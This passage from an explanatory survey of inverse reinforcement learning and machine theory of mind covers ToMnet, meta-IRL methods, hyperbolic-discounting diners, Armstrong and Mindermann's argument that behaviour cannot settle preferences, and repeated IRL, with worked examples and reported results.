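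The researchers compared versions of ToMnet with and without the character net and the mental state net. They also gave the full version embeddings that belonged to other agents. These are the log losses for the next action of held-out agents, where a guess of 20 per cent for everything would again score 1.61:

| What ToMnet could use | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Present state of the world only | 1.12 |
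| Current episode so far | 0.98 |
| Past episodes | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.73 |
| Both, with another agent's embedding | 1.69 |

The first row is a generic model, and adding information about the individual improves predictions considerably. With both sources, the loss on the training agents was 0.72, almost the same as on the held-out ones, so ToMnet had not merely memorised the agents it trained on. The last row shows the result of applying a model of one agent to another. As with the unusual commuter and the stranger, this is worse than having no individual model, and here even slightly worse than guessing.

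Past episodes were much more useful than the current one for predicting which object an agent would take. They cut the loss from 0.36 to 0.16, while the current episode alone cut it only to 0.30. This makes sense because a favourite object is a lasting trait.

The embedding for these agents had eight numbers, and at first the researchers could see no pattern in them. They then added a penalty for every bit of information the embedding carried. With the penalty, ToMnet used two of the numbers for the agent's species and two for its favourite object, and left the other four unused. For blind agents, it left the favourite at its default value, which is correct because the favourite isn't identifiable from the behaviour of an agent that can't see the objects.

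The penalty also helped the researchers discover that the sighted agents without memory fell into two groups. Comparing the predictions for each group showed that one followed walls by the right-hand rule and the other by the left-hand rule. Both are well-known ways of getting around a maze without remembering it. The reward doesn't favour either rule, and the agents had the same design and training, so the difference presumably comes from chance events while each network was learning.

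Wall-following is a quirk of the planner. A method that could adjust only the reward would have to assign some agents a reward for going clockwise. With ToMnet, nobody had to list wall-following beforehand as a possible difference between agents, which is the main advantage of learning the population prior from examples.

### Agents that are wrong about the world

In the same kind of maze, the researchers gave objects a 10 per cent chance of swapping places when an agent stepped on the marked square. An agent that could see the swap changed course, but if the swap happened out of its sight, it headed back to where its favourite object had been. Psychologists use a similar set-up, the Sally-Anne test, to see whether children understand that someone else can be mistaken.

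ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including the swaps that an agent missed, but it correctly predicted that agents would carry on as before after a swap they could not see. It did this for held-out agents, even when its training data contained no swaps. However, it represented the limit of an agent's vision only imprecisely, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect behaviour.

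When agents had different fields of view, ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each one could see, and then predict which changes that agent would miss. It easily distinguished blind agents and those with a 3 × 3 window from the rest, but had more difficulty telling 7 × 7 agents from 9 × 9 agents, probably because they rarely behave differently.

ToMnet could achieve these results without representing beliefs as such, by learning that far-off changes rarely affect an agent's next move. In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. It learned that agents with narrower fields of view are more often mistaken. The researchers doubt that this method will scale as it stands, because outside a simulation nobody has a record of what other agents believe at each moment.

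### What the embedding leaves out

ToMnet predicts behaviour without working out a reward function. With the goal-seeking agents this made little difference, because the researchers could read each agent's favourite object off a two-number embedding. But the training only rewards good predictions, so the commuter who loves the river and the one who is wrong about the barrier would get the same embedding, because they take the same walks.

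A planner can use a reward function in a new kind of world, whereas an embedding is useful only to the prediction net trained to use it. ToMnet was tested only in grids like the ones it was trained on.

The agents also kept no memory between episodes, so they couldn't learn from one episode to the next or get used to being watched. The design of the character net relies on this. Because the embedding is a sum, the order of past episodes makes no difference, and old episodes count as much as recent ones. An observer of a real commuter would want to notice a change in her habits, such as taking the river route every day since March.

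Jara-Ettinger objects to the amount of training. He points out that deep IRL of this kind takes 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the 32 million figure and attributes it to ToMnet. The figure matches ToMnet's training schedule of 2 million batches of 16 examples.

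The figure may be higher than necessary, since Rabinowitz and colleagues did not systematically tune their settings. It also counts the data on the whole population, while each agent had to supply only a few episodes, or even a few single moves. An observer who will meet thousands of similar agents can reuse the initial training for all of them.

For people, the number of distinct individuals may be a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. In the experiment with trained networks, each of the 120 training agents appeared about 267,000 times on average. A simulated agent can produce that much behaviour on demand, but a commuter can't. Jara-Ettinger also objects that such networks generalise poorly to new tasks and environments. That objection is harder to answer, because ToMnet's held-out agents came from the same populations as its training agents and acted in the same kind of world.

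### Learning a prior over explicit rewards

Other researchers have used meta-learning while keeping the reward function explicit. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) train a neural network that computes rewards. They look for initial weights from which one or a few small adjustments should be enough to fit a new reward function to a handful of demonstrations.

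The café example shows why a starting point can act as a prior. Suppose the observer's estimate starts at 5 minutes and the commuter's first reading is 8. The error is half the squared difference between them, and its slope at 5 is −3. A *gradient step* moves the estimate against the slope by a chosen fraction. With a fraction of 0.1, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.3, the same estimate that partial pooling gave after one reading. In this simple case, the starting point is the population mean and the size of the step is the weight on her own record. Further steps increase that weight, which reaches about half after seven steps.

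In the full method, the program splits the demonstrations for each training task into two sets. From a starting point shared by all the tasks, it adjusts the reward function with a gradient step on the first set and measures how probable the adjusted function makes the second. It then changes the starting point so that the same procedure will make the second set more probable. Fitting one reward function to all the tasks would instead produce a generic model. The starting point doesn't have to suit any task well, as long as it is a short step away from reward functions that do. Xu and colleagues tested the method on new tasks in two image-based domains and report that it needed substantially less data than existing methods.

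As in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's multitask IRL, each "task" could be a different person with different wants. However, the method assumes that all demonstrators choose by the same rule, a close relative of the Boltzmann formula in which the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. The observer therefore learns an explicit reward for each person but uses one generic planner for everybody.

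Lantao Yu and colleagues take an approach closer to ToMnet's in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). Their program summarises the demonstrations in a context variable, which works much like an embedding, and feeds it into a reward function that all tasks share. The context variable then represents what the demonstrator wants, and a planner can use the resulting reward.

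Both methods need a simulated environment for every training task, as Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalize and Guide*. That would be awkward with people, because recording someone's walks is easier than simulating their neighbourhood. Liu and Zhang's own method, MPG, needs only recordings of the other tasks and practice in the new one. It rewards a robot for behaviour that, according to a network trained on recordings of many tasks, fits the few demonstrations of the new task. It also rewards the robot for moving back towards familiar situations after straying from those demonstrations.

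Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a drawer. It succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competing method for each task. Lantao Yu and colleagues' method averaged only 11.0 per cent. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the resources meta-training requires, since every method had a fixed training budget. The comparison puts Yu and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because it is designed to prepare for many future tasks and the test covered only one at a time.

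As expected with partial pooling, other people's data became less useful as the target's own data grew. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG no longer had a clear advantage. In block stacking, performance improved as the number of distinct other tasks rose from 2 to 4, then levelled off.

None of this shows how well MPG would learn a person's quirks. The tasks varied in their goals and in where the objects and the robot arm started, but no test involved different people doing the same task in different ways. MPG also rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, so if a demonstrator had a bad habit, the robot would probably learn to value it.

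### A cook that models its partner

ToMnet has several successors. Mao and colleagues describe CogToM, which replaces the network with a model of how people make decisions from remembered cases, and ToMnet+, which predicts social preferences. They say the field has no standard tests, so it is hard to tell which model is better.

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) makes the observer a participant in the task. Two simulated cooks work together in Overcooked, and one uses a version of ToMnet to model the other from what it observes. A second network then uses the embeddings to plan for both cooks. Each partner has one of seven reward profiles. Some reward cooking or serving, one rewards only staying close to the other cook, and one rewards nothing.

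The researchers paired the planning cook with partners of all seven profiles, and each team earned 20 points for every soup it delivered. In some games the cook had records of four earlier games with the same kind of partner. In the others it had no records and had to build its embedding from the first 100 of the game's 200 steps.

| What the planner could use | Points with four earlier games | Points without |
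|---|---|---|
| Neither its own role nor a model of its partner | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Its own role | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Its own role and a model of its partner | 23.5 | 12.5 |

Modelling the partner raised the team's result from less than one soup per game to slightly more than one when there were earlier games to learn from. Two cooks that had trained together scored 42.0, so there was still a lot of room for improvement. Without earlier games, the partner model had no measurable benefit.

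The cook does seem to have recognised its partner, but only after playing part of the game with a poor model. The average probability that it gave to the partner's true profile rose to as much as 0.89 as a game went on. Sequeira and colleagues also point to the training, in which the networks always had four earlier games to work with. They recommend varying the number of past observations and sometimes giving none, as ToMnet's training on goal-seeking agents did.

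Even the "unknown" partners had one of the seven profiles from the training data. The experiment therefore tested how a cook copes when it has no record of a partner but has seen that kind of partner before. It did not test partners whose preferences were new to the cook.

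## Telling what a person wants from how that person errs

A robot that copies a person's habits also copies the bad ones. To help someone do better, an observer has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) work through the case of a diner who plans a healthy meal but ends up in a doughnut shop.

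Alice can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a doughnut chain. She ignores the nearer branch and takes the shortest route to the café, but at the last moment she turns into the second branch, which is on the way. This is a poor plan whichever food she prefers, because she could have kept walking to the café or gone to the nearer branch for a doughnut.

### How a diner changes her mind on the way

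Evans and colleagues explain her walk with hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the agent's impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100. An agent that discounts rewards by the same factor for each day of delay never does this, because delaying both payments equally doesn't change the ratio between their values.

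In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting and then regretted. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −9 afterwards, for a total of 1, while the café is worth 8. The nearer branch is 3 steps from the start, the second branch 4 and the café 7. A longer way to the café takes 9 steps and avoids both branches. With k = 1, Alice values her options like this:

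| Option | At the start | One step from the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the direct route | 8/8 = 1.0 | 8/5 = 1.6 |
| Café by the longer way | 8/10 = 0.8 | |
| Nearer branch | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.7 | |
| Second branch | 10/5 − 9/6 = 0.5 | 10/2 − 9/3 = 2.0 |

Alice is a *naive* planner, who assumes she will keep weighing things as she does now. She sets off for the café but gives in to a doughnut on the way. Beth has the same tastes and k, but she is a *sophisticated* planner, who predicts her own changes of mind. She knows the direct route would end in a doughnut worth 0.5 to her now, so she takes the longer way and eats at the café.

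### What the observer concludes

The observer in this model is uncertain about the diner's tastes, which restaurants she believes are open, her k, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. A program gives every combination of these a prior probability and calculates how probable the observed walk is under each. The conclusion about her tastes therefore depends on the conclusion about her planning.

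In the example, suppose the observer knows everything except the café's reward. If Alice is naive, that reward must be more than 5.6, or she would have gone to the nearer branch, and less than 10, or she would have resisted the second one. If the observer wrongly assumes that she plans perfectly and doesn't discount, it concludes from her choice of the doughnut that the café is worth at most 1. If Beth is sophisticated, her walk implies a reward between 7 and 10. Below 7 she would have settled for the nearer branch, and above 10 she could have walked past the second one safely.

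False beliefs could also explain what Alice and Beth did. Alice may have wanted a doughnut all along and not known that the nearer branch was open. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, found it closed and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the diner choose the café on two other occasions and then rated explanations of Alice's walk or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and to avoiding it. In another, 71 people saw one of the walks without this history and wrote their own explanations. Like the model's conclusions, their explanations favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Seeing the two earlier choices was apparently enough to change how people interpreted the walk.

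In the hardest test, the same diner eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by Beth's detour. The model gave a probability of 59 per cent that she prefers the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she prefers doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 27 (54 per cent) chose the café, a split that could easily arise by chance. The result suggests that the judges did more than count meals, but it is weak evidence that they reasoned as the model did. Human judgement is also only a proxy for what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities.

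### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Evans and colleagues had to decide which kinds of planner to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no observer can avoid such a decision. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which together produce a policy π = p(R). The observer sees only the policy and has to recover R and p from it.

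Take a commuter who drives to work by the fastest road every day. All of these pairs produce her behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best route | −1 for every minute |
| Always picks the worst route | +1 for every minute |
| Takes the fastest road whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Takes whatever action pays most at once | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |

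The argument has four steps.

1. Behaviour can reveal a policy and nothing more. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.
2. Any reward function fits any policy. The planner in the third row ignores its rewards, so it would fit just as well with any others. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer can't rule out a single reward function. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.
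3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy from them, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows consist of little more than the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The pair in the second row is the one in the first with two minus signs added, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal perfectly from someone who is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite goal.
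4. The explanation that people would accept is more complex than the policy. It has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy doesn't supply these judgements. People from different cultures disagree about them, and so does the same person on different occasions.

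Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second step. The third depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is very short. They conjecture the fourth. If it were false, the empty explanations would no longer be simpler than the right one, but the observer still couldn't tell a reward from its negation.

They also rebut several attempts to rescue simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the empty explanations, because these can run about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner or of the reward function doesn't exclude them either, because each has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude the last two rows of the table, but an observer could then use one row for some situations and the other for the rest, which would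 be no more sensible.

Seeing more of the same person doesn't solve the problem. An observer who knows that an agent is optimal can narrow down its reward by watching it in new environments. Here the policy already covers every environment, and all four pairs predict the same behaviour in each of them. In the first section, the signs outside the commuter's house let the observer tell a love of the river from a false belief about the barrier, but the observer had assumed that she would believe the signs and act on them sensibly.

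The observer needs assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a mistake and which wants are plausible, and observation alone can't supply them. People constantly judge one another's wants and errors, and often agree. Since the argument applies to people as much as to programs, people must already share some of these assumptions.

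Looking inside the agent might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing to him. They write a program for each motive. The money-seeking program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The flattering program estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call on this hand, but reading the code seems to show which motive Alice has. This works only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and the quantities in a human brain have no labels.

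### Learning the planner from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few assumptions are enough for a program to learn a person's planner from data. They assume that the person plans in the same way in all similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because the same behavior could come from someone who has the opposite goals and plans badly in every task. So they also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

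The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. A program can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

When the rewards are known for 7,000 tasks, the program learns the planner from those tasks and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

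The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids with positive or negative rewards on seven squares. One was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with Beth's foresight. A myopic one noticed only nearby rewards. An overconfident one underestimated its risk of slipping and walked close to dangerous squares, while an underconfident one made wide detours. Each of these six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, making 12 in all.

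For each method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured the result as a percentage of the highest reward possible. These are averages over the demonstrators:

| How the observer treats the planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
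| Network that learns from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts near-optimal and then learns | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner with no bias built in | 96 | 48 | 72 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. But the network only approximates planning, which reduced the reward obtained. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner led to 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, and the learned networks to about 87 or 88 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this conclusion for demonstrators without noise, where an observer did better by ignoring the bias and planning exactly, but not for noisy demonstrators, where the exact planner did badly and the learned ones did well.

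The near-optimal start was essential. Without it, the program that learned the planner and rewards together reached only 2.6 per cent of the possible reward. Yet the same program was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner, which inferred the best rewards for that demonstrator, predicted only 26 per cent. Accuracy is a rough measure here, because several actions are often equally good. Still, a model can predict a person well while being almost completely wrong about what the person wants, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Models of individual chess players avoid this problem because they predict moves without inferring any reward.

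No person will provide behaviour from 8,000 tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest learning a prior over planners from many people, as ToMnet learns about agents in general, so that each individual needs to provide less data. They also acknowledge that people may have different biases in different kinds of task, which would undermine their main assumption.

### Inferring how long someone thinks

An observer needs much less data if it already knows how a person plans and has to learn only the point at which they stop planning. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer a limit on how much computing an agent does before it acts.

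They illustrate the idea with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the way there is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding the way takes more searching, even though the walk isn't any longer. The Boltzmann formula can't explain this difference, because it depends only on how good each option really is. An agent that can look only a few moves ahead would behave this way. This explanation also suggests that pointing the agent in the right direction at the start would help it.

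In the model, each agent has its own probabilities of stopping after one step of computation, two steps and so on. These limits are called *inference budgets*. The observer looks for the rewards and budget probabilities that together make the recorded actions most probable. Planning separately for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use planning procedures that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any time. A single run up to the largest budget gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

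They tested the model on routes, utterances and chess moves. The routes came from five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. The model recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent and did not clearly distinguish the agents. The maze test was easy in one respect, because the agents planned exactly as the first model assumes.

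The utterances came from nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three colours and another has to pick it out. A speaker can simply name the colour, or think about how the listener might misunderstand. For example, if two of the colours are purple, "blue" may be a better description of the bluer one. The budget here is the number of steps of such reasoning. By the model's estimates, the least successful pairs of players spoke only literally, while better pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. The estimates showed such reasoning only in the hardest rounds.

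These budgets barely improved predictions of which colour a speaker meant. With separate budgets for six levels of skill, accuracy was 84.0 per cent, compared with 83.9 for a Boltzmann version and 83.3 for a model with no such reasoning. With separate budgets for three levels of difficulty, accuracy fell to 82.7 per cent.

In chess, the budget is the number of positions that a search program examines before it moves. The reward is known, since both players want to win, so the model infers only the budget. The inferred budget grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. The model predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves. Copying human play without search predicted 42.1 per cent, and a fixed search of 100 positions predicted 43.6 per cent.

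The budgets for human players describe groups, such as everyone within a range of ratings. The method would allow a separate budget for each player, but Jacob and colleagues did not test that on people. Their results show that strong players search more than weak ones, but not whether two players with the same rating differ in a lasting way, which an observer would need to know to model either one individually.

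### When modelling a bias helps and when it misleads

An observer can learn more from a mistake they understand than from good planning. If Alice had planned perfectly and without discounting, she would have gone to the café, and the observer would have learned only that the café is worth more than 1 to her. Because she gave in, an observer who knows her bias can infer that its value is between 5.6 and 10.

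Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an agent's biases can often make its reward function easier to identify. They simulated eight departures from perfect planning in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems. An observer who knew the agent's bias exactly had to identify its reward function among 64 possibilities. After 30 observed steps, seven of the eight biases, each at its most favourable strength, made the reward easier to identify than perfect planning did. The exception was a bias in how strongly the agent feels gains and losses. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the biases made the task harder.

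They also give an example from driving. A driver who plans well merges and stays in her lane whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver's behaviour shows whether she likes speed, because she starts to overtake on the right if she does and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

In the same study, an observer that treated a biased agent as merely noisy sometimes drew worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept to its prior. The observer who thought that Alice's café was worth at most 1 made this kind of mistake. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength could still do better than one that assumed noise.

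*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) has an encouraging result and a discouraging one, which is that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, a person might behave as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward function they are strongly drawn to exactly the actions the observer happened to record. Those actions are then excellent evidence for that reward function, but an observer with the standard model can't know this and infers a different one. If actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal, the exception can be so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour.

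Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk has to match the observer's data. For better-behaved people they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

The model's error is the extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the observer's model instead of the person's true probabilities. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of the person's actions change with the rewards. With this bound, a better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error in the reward.

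The proof requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Many biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

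The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For a person whose discount factor differs from the one in the model, Hong and colleagues limit the model's error to

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference between the factors) / ((1 − one factor) × (1 − the other))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula gives an upper bound of about 7.3 on the error. An observer who gave every action a probability of 25 per cent would have an error of at most 1.39. The formula therefore guarantees very little even when the two discount factors are almost equal, and the reasons for optimism come mainly from the experiments.

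In those experiments, Hong and colleagues first simulated agents that moved on grids and were short-sighted or overestimated their control. They then simulated agents that played a spacecraft-landing game and misjudged how much a given amount of power would accelerate the craft. Small errors in the observer's model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards the way people really played.

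However, they merged the ten players' records into one imitation of human play, so they tested a generic human model, not a model of any one player. They also assumed that someone with the correct model could identify the true reward. Their result therefore shows how much an error in the model matters, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's question of how an observer could find the correct model at all.

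### Learning from people who are all imperfect

Beginners are a common source of model error, because their planning changes while the observer watches. Hong and colleagues included simulated agents that had not finished learning the landing game, and again found that small errors in the model did little damage to the inferred reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyzes learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy approaches zero over time, and learners who gradually approach Boltzmann choice. For each kind, it proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and proves that other guarantees are impossible.

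Another approach considers only how well each person performs, without modelling the planner. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the observer specifies an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of optimal. The observer then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. These functions form the *feasible reward set*.

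Suppose the observer knows that Alice's meal is worth at most 7 less than her best option. Her doughnut has a total value of 1, so the café is worth at most 8, which only just allows the true value. If the observer overestimates her and sets the limit at 3, it concludes that the café is worth at most 4, which rules out the true value. The method is therefore only as reliable as these limits. Kim and colleagues admit that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

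The limits serve as a normative assumption. If they are tight enough, they exclude the negated reward, under which a competent person would be doing almost the worst thing possible. They never exclude a constant reward, because nobody can fall short under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward function from the feasible set under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor way of behaving.

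Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can come close to the set of rewards that fit optimal behaviour even if no demonstrator is good overall, as long as their strengths together cover enough of the task.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise walked as if there were none. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 is ideal. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. For a method based on Boltzmann-like choice, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method infers a reward that makes the recorded behaviour probable, and the demonstrators mostly ignored the portals.

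In a second test, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made errors with the other four. The trained model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The Boltzmann-like method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

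The demonstrators in both tests differed only in what they knew how to do. The method depends on their all wanting the same thing, because it looks for a single reward function that suits everybody. If one diner gives in to doughnuts and another truly prefers them, the observer would need a separate feasible set for each and would lose the method's main advantage, which is that one person's strengths make up for another's mistakes.

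## One person across many tasks: repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues' demonstrators shared a goal but differed in what they could do. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study one person who plans perfectly and has the same observer across many tasks. They ask how often the observer will misjudge her before it has learned enough about her.

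The person's reward in each task is the sum of two parts. One part, θ, is her own and never changes. The other, R, comes with the task, and the observer knows it. For example, getting coffee and driving to the office have different goals, but she has the same concern for her health, her money and the law in both. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a tight space, while θ would include a preference for not boxing in the car next to it.

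In each task, the observer proposes a policy. The person accepts it if it is within ε of the best one by her own standards, θ + R. Otherwise, the proposal counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates what she would have done. A limit on the number of mistakes therefore also limits how many demonstrations she has to give.

### What one task leaves open

As in ordinary IRL, a single task can't identify θ. If the commuter walks to work by the river, she may like the water, dislike the market square on the other route, or both. Another task helps only if these explanations predict different choices in it.

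Amin and colleagues prove that two versions of θ lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant, meaning the same number added to every state. This holds because their tasks never end. After arriving, the person stays at her destination and keeps collecting rewards, which count for less the later they come, so a constant adds the same amount to every policy's total. In the first section, a constant changed the commuter's best route only because her walk ended on arrival.

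Any other difference shows up in some task. Suppose the observer can't tell whether she values the river at 0.3 and the square at −0.6, or both at 0.3. The observer can set a task in which R is −0.3 in both places and 0 elsewhere. If she values both at 0.3, she won't care where she goes, but if she values the square at −0.6, she will avoid it. The known reward also lets the observer learn the scale of her wants, which is usually impossible in IRL. A reward of 0.5 for standing in the square is enough to bring someone there who minds it by 0.3, but not someone who minds it by 0.6.

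Adding a constant to all her rewards makes no difference, so Amin and colleagues set the reward of one reference state, say an ordinary street, to 0. They assume that her other rewards lie between −1 and 1.

### When the observer chooses the tasks

If the observer can design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each task, the person starts in a random state other than the reference state and must permanently either stay there or move to the reference state. She stays if θ + R is above 0 and leaves if it is below 0, so the observer can set R to −0.5 to learn whether θ is above or below 0.5.

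Here are three rounds for the commuter, whose true values are 0.3 for the river and −0.6 for the square:

| Round | R at the river | Her choice | Range left | R at the square | Her choice | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stays | 0 to 1 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |

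The midpoints of the remaining ranges are 0.375 and −0.625, and neither can be off by more than 0.125. Each further round halves this maximum, so seven rounds are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. In general, the observer needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations for an accuracy of ε.

The number of states doesn't affect this bound, because each demonstration here shows what she would do in every state, so a demonstration in a world with a thousand states records a thousand of her choices. The observer also needs a lot of control over her world, including the ability to create states she can never leave and to set rewards freely.

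### When tasks arrive in any order

Usually the observer can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which an opponent picks each task to make the observer err. They describe a policy by a list x, which gives the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. The policy's value is (θ + R) · x, the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its share. The observer has to learn d numbers, one for each state except the reference state.

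1. The observer starts with a ball that contains every possible θ. Its guess, c, is the centre.
2. In each task, it proposes the policy that would be best if θ were c.
3. If she accepts, the observer changes nothing.
4. If she demonstrates a better policy x\*, the observer compares it with its own policy x. By the observer's guess, x was at least as good, so (c + R) · (x\* − x) ≤ 0. By her standards it was worse by more than ε, so (θ + R) · (x\* − x) > ε. Subtracting one from the other removes R and leaves (θ − c) · (x\* − x) > ε. The true θ therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre.
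5. The observer discards the half on the other side. It draws the smallest ellipsoid, or stretched ball, around the half that remains, and the centre of this ellipsoid is its new guess.

Suppose the observer's guess is 0 for both the river and the square, and the commuter has an errand for which R slightly favours the square, by 0.05. The observer proposes a route that spends 40 per cent of the time in the square, but she would rather spend that time by the river. To her, the river route is better by 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.31. This is more than ε = 0.1, so the proposal counts as a mistake, and the observer discards every θ that ranks the square above the river.

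The new ellipsoid also covers some of what the observer has discarded, and when there are many dimensions it is nearly as large as the old one. By a standard result, its volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume. With d = 10, each mistake removes at least 4.4 per cent of the remaining volume, so it takes at most 16 mistakes to halve it.

The mistakes must eventually stop, because the observer never discards a θ that is within ε/2 of the truth in every state. A small region around the truth always survives, and the ellipsoid can't become smaller than that region. Comparing its volume with that of the starting ball gives

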